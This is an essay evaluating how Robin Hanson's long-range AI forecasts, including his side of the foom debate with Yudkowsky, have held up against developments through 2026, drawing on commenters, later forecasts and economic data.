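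Yudkowsky estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's, and that perhaps a 1996 one could too. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". This describes AlexNet well, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom. Its builders used mostly old techniques but ran them on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network.

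Hanson deserves less credit for this if the record includes his views from 1994. He suspected then that existing computers were already fast enough to run a slow AI lawyer, which is close to Yudkowsky's claim about desktops.

Whether AI can do without human knowledge is undecided because two kinds of AI provide conflicting evidence. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that it can. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, since he had always expected narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. GPT-4, by contrast, learned from a large share of everything people have written. The author would favor Hanson if language models prove more important to general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero. So far they have mattered much more, although developers now also train them on problems with checkable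 answers, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

The author concluded that Hanson's record looked "a little better", but could see arguments for anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Hanson won three of the five easier questions, but two of those wins come from the same fact, the convergence of designs, and counting them once gives a tie. All three wins concern whether a single AI could race ahead of the rest of the world, so they don't support his view that human-level AI is a long way off.

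### Objections from commenters

Several commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought Yudkowsky should have won the question about AIs sharing what they have learned. One pointed out that two language models can't simply exchange their internal representations, and that companies usually train a new model from scratch. Another replied that researchers can merge two models by averaging their parameters. This works only if the models share a starting point and early training, which rival companies' models don't.

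Researchers have connected an existing image model to an existing language model using only a simple conversion step, and hobbyists have improved weak models by training them on GPT-4's answers. Methods and outputs therefore spread easily, as Hanson expected, but the internal contents of two finished models are still hard to combine.

The commenters also argued about computing power. One thought that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer than from a shipment of modern graphics chips, because they spend most of their time working out what to build. The post's author would probably have chosen the paper too, but asked what important AI method had ever worked without a lot of computing power.

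The author also compared the sources of progress between 2012 and 2020. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, and the price of computing fell by a smaller factor. But the computing used in the largest training runs rose more than 10,000-fold, so spending per run must have grown more than 200-fold. By these figures, higher spending contributed more than either better algorithms or cheaper chips. Another commenter cited estimates for image recognition in which algorithms and computing contributed about equally. Both comparisons are evidence against Yudkowsky's view that algorithms would dominate, but neither shows that algorithms were unimportant.

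An objection more damaging to Hanson is that the scoring treats his related statements too separately. One commenter argued that Hanson admired Cyc because he thought intelligence needs a great deal of custom engineering for different skills, a view that would have led him to expect deep learning to fail. If so, his misjudgment of Cyc reflected a broader mistake about how AI would develop. The author agreed that Hanson had expected skills to be harder to acquire and said this could count as another point for Yudkowsky. The author did not score Hanson's 2008 remark that feeding raw data into the right architecture was "pure fantasy". That remark supports the commenter, and scoring it separately would have made the result less favorable to Hanson.

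A shorter list in the comments is probably a better summary than the post's own count. Its writer would have postponed judgment on most of the questions but was prepared to call two groups of them "unambiguously already":

- Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on short timelines and on very general AI designs.
- Hanson had an obvious advantage on the importance of computing power, on massive investment, and on large projects that sell their output to the world.

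The writer added that these questions "aren't literally settled", though the odds had moved very far since the debate. Yudkowsky gets the point about timelines in this list, which the post did not score as a separate question. But he had risked little on timelines, because he declined to forecast a date during the debate, saying "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

One commenter in 2023 did not accept language models as evidence, because he or she thought they were an impressive toy that could not reason and that hand-written methods such as Cyc's were still the only real path to human-level AI. On that view, Hanson wins on Cyc, Yudkowsky wins on algorithms, and the race between emulation and other AI is a draw. Models have since solved important open problems in mathematics, which makes this position very hard to hold.

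Another reader objected to scoring the predictions at all, writing that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out after the evidence is in, it may have been astrology all along. This criticism is too harsh on the bets with set dates that Hanson made later, but fair to most of the foom debate. The post's author had found it painful to search that debate for clear predictions, and advised readers to ignore anyone who boasts of a great track record without pointing to specific predictions.

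Events in 2026 have reopened part of the dispute over foom. AI now speeds up AI research at Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that this acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research takes off during 2027. Yudkowsky had emphasized this kind of feedback, but he described a foom that would take weeks or hours and could start on a computer in a basement. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of research over about a year, using enormous data centers. Other developers have also sped up, though by less. The evidence still seems to fit Hanson's picture better, but it supports him less strongly than it did in 2023.

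### Would Hanson have expected GPT-3?

Yudkowsky thinks his views have held up better than Hanson's, and GPT-3 is one of his main reasons. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him telling the AI researcher Richard Ngo that "Robin did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected that developers would have to train AI separately for many subjects, with little carrying over from one to another. Yudkowsky says he answered at the time that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars, so the same general abilities must serve for many tasks.

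The post's author searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find this argument. Yudkowsky did predict there that an AI able to do research in biology would also be able to learn many other jobs. He compared a mind with only one humanlike skill to a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers. That prediction is about how broad a capable AI's abilities would be, not whether the AI's design would be simple.

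Yudkowsky makes a stronger case that Hanson was wrong than that he himself was right. Hanson supported Cyc and believed that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. Both positions suggest that a single network trained on ordinary text should not be able to write poems, translate and program. Yudkowsky admits that GPT-3 surprised him too, because its design was simpler and it worked across more subjects than he had argued for. He describes reality as "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". So both men underestimated simple, general systems, but Hanson underestimated them more.

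A critic of Yudkowsky's forecasts has given Hanson a similarly mixed assessment. The critic thought Hanson was wrong about Cyc and too confident that AI would need many separate modules, and did not want to claim that he had done well in the debate. But the critic thought Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky's hope that a small team could find a few deep insights and build a world-changing AI on mid-2000s hardware.

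Hanson's defenders could reply that his broad picture of gradual progress still held after GPT-3, because models improved steadily as developers added computing power. Yudkowsky objects that people can nearly always find some smooth curve afterward, so it matters whether they named the curve beforehand. Hanson had named falling hardware costs as the cause of AI's successes in general, but he had not predicted that a language model would benefit so much.

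### Was his method sound even where the details were wrong?

The 2023 post defends Hanson's method more firmly than his forecasting record. Hanson preferred concepts, mostly from economics, that had already produced good forecasts. He argued that people can't reliably tell a real explanation of the past from one they have fitted to it afterward. Yudkowsky relied on new concepts and on arguments from human evolution and brain size, and his predictions about computing power mostly failed.

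This defense could have failed but has held up. Hanson would have been wrong to rely on economic reasoning if AI projects in 2023 had still used a dozen incompatible designs and improvements to one had been useless for the rest.

Hanson got his timelines by polling veteran researchers and counting earlier waves of excitement about AI, not from economic theory. In Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from around late 2022, he reasoned that if enthusiasts have made the same kind of forecast five times and been wrong, the chance that they are right this time is perhaps no more than one in five.

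One in five is a sensible probability for fast AI progress, and it would not look foolish now. A forecaster who gave fast progress even odds would have assigned it only two and a half times as much. However, Hanson went much lower in the same interview. When asked to compare fast AI progress with the idea that UFOs are alien craft, to which he gives a prior probability of about one in a thousand, he said fast AI progress was more likely but wasn't sure by how much. Five failed booms can't justify odds anywhere near one in a thousand.

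Forecasting tournaments offer some general support for the outside view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of a large tournament from 2022, found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Experts and forecasters with excellent records scored about equally well. But the institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. AI has been changing quickly since 2022, so the two rules give very different forecasts for it. Extending the trend would have predicted rapid progress, and the trend is as much a part of the outside view as the old booms are.

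Defenders who call Hanson's misses "details" should also say which misses would not be details. His main claim was that human-level AI is probably centuries away, so his forecast is mainly about the speed of progress. If AI reaches human level by 2040, this defense will have failed for his timelines, even if his economic concepts have worked well elsewhere.

### Was he wrong about ability but right about consequences?

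So far, the national statistics fit this defense. AI can do far more than Hanson expected, while growth and employment have stayed within their usual ranges. The defense is a real prediction because an early jump in either one would have counted against it.

Hanson's prediction of little near-term economic change does little to distinguish him from other forecasters. Todd wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but also that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most of the forecasters he reviewed also expected no large effect on GDP or jobs by late 2026. Since people with short and long timelines made the same near-term prediction, getting it right is no evidence for a long timeline.

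Hanson was also wrong about some economic consequences. He bet that GPT models would earn less than $1 billion before 2025, and revenue has since beaten almost everyone's forecasts. According to Todd, forecasters with excellent records expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a deliberately aggressive scenario, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The defense can therefore only refer to consequences for the whole economy, where effects would appear last.

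Hanson's own theory raises a larger problem. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates the direction people expect AI to take from the speed and scale they expect. He describes a group who think AI will soon automate AI research, become far more capable than people and then transform the world very quickly. Hanson has long agreed with much of the last step, since he also expects explosive growth once human-level AI arrives.

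Hanson therefore disagrees with this group mostly about when AI will reach human level. If he is badly wrong about that, his own theory implies that large economic effects will follow soon afterward. He can be wrong about AI's abilities and still be right that its economic effects will come slowly, but only while AI falls short of human level or costs too much to replace people.

### Has standard economics described events well?

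Standard economics has described the AI industry fairly well. Large firms have invested enormous sums, competitors have copied each other's methods, and customers have needed time to find profitable uses. If a single secret project had suddenly outgrown the rest of the economy, that would have been evidence against standard economics, but this has not happened so far.

Economics is much less useful for predicting what AI will be able to do. Theories of investment and trade can't predict whether a program will pass the Turing test in 2025 or in 2225. Hanson's 2016 argument from share prices was also ordinary economics, but share prices were evidence only of what investors believed at the time, and investors had not foreseen language models either.

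Hanson's economics is also not always standard. Few economists would forecast a world economy that doubles every few months, as *The Age of Em* does, so a defense based on views economists share applies much better to his 2025 essay than to that book.

If growth is still ordinary in the 2030s, Hanson will also have to share the credit with other forecasters. Asterisk discusses a chart in which the economist Tom Cunningham sorts forecasts of AI's economic impact into two groups, "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists", which have disagreed for several years. Ordinary growth would be a success for most of the second group, including people who never predicted that AI itself would advance slowly.

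### How his contemporaries did

Many people besides Hanson expected slower progress. Todd found that forecasters with excellent records and the general public underestimated recent progress the most, while AI researchers did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

The table shows how some published numerical forecasts have held up. Its time horizon is METR's measure of task length. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that by early March she thought her January forecast was much too low. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario they had helped to write.

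| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Much too slow |
| Cotra | A time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by early March | Probably too slow |
| Epoch AI's survey | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
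| Lifland and Kokotajlo | The pace of *AI 2027* | About 65% of that pace in 2025, revised in July 2026 to about 75% | Too fast |

The best model had a time horizon of about five hours when Cotra made her forecast. More than half of the growth she expected for the year, measured in doublings, happened within two months. But the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a range from about 5 to 66 hours.

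Two of these forecasts concern the same mathematics test. Todd was more optimistic than most of his forecasting panel, yet he expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than the people in Epoch AI's survey correctly expected a year earlier. The survey's median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low, but its results show that the general underestimate was avoidable, since some people expected roughly what happened.

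Comparing Hanson directly with any of them would be unfair, because they were forecasting one or two years ahead with ChatGPT already in use, while he was looking decades or centuries ahead and began long before it existed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 are a closer comparison. They gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2061, and a year later Hanson predicted it would take two to four centuries without emulation. Both forecasts now look slow, but his was slower by at least a century and a half.

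Todd and Cotra also responded differently to being wrong. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had stopped by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate. Cotra revised hers within two months.

### Has Hanson changed his mind?

In his 2025 essay *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson restated his forecast of slow change. He also worried that a falling population might halt innovation before transformative AI arrived, which makes sense only if he still thought such AI could take a very long time.

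Hanson has conceded some points. By 2011 he had allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. In the early 2020s he reduced his preference for emulation over language models to "a bit more likely". He also now expects the current boom to end later than he once did. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that booms come roughly every 30 years and that the one from the 2010s was near its "tail end", or at least past its peak. In 2025 he still expected it to end, although the intervening years had brought more investment and faster progress than the 2010s.

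Hanson's statements about what would change his mind are of limited help in judging his forecasts. In 2019 he said he would reconsider if single, large innovations greatly improved AI, and people still disagree about whether this has happened. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader attributed the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to more computing power and at most two real insights. The post's author cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who credits a hundred small improvements. If Altman is right, AI improved very quickly without meeting Hanson's condition. The condition tests his theory of how progress happens, so it could give him no reason to revise his dates even if AI reached human level through thousands of small steps.

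In the interview, Hanson also distinguished direct measures of a problem from indirect ones. He wanted to see AI get out of control in high-stakes uses before worrying much about that danger, because people secure a bank's computers more carefully than a video game. His interviewer asked whether such evidence might come too late. Hanson had already granted that indirect measures "can give earlier warnings". The same reasoning applies to his economic forecasts, where test scores and time horizons are the indirect measures and jobs and growth are the direct ones. By his own reasoning, the rapid gains in AI ability since 2022 should have made him expect economic effects sooner, even though national statistics have barely changed.
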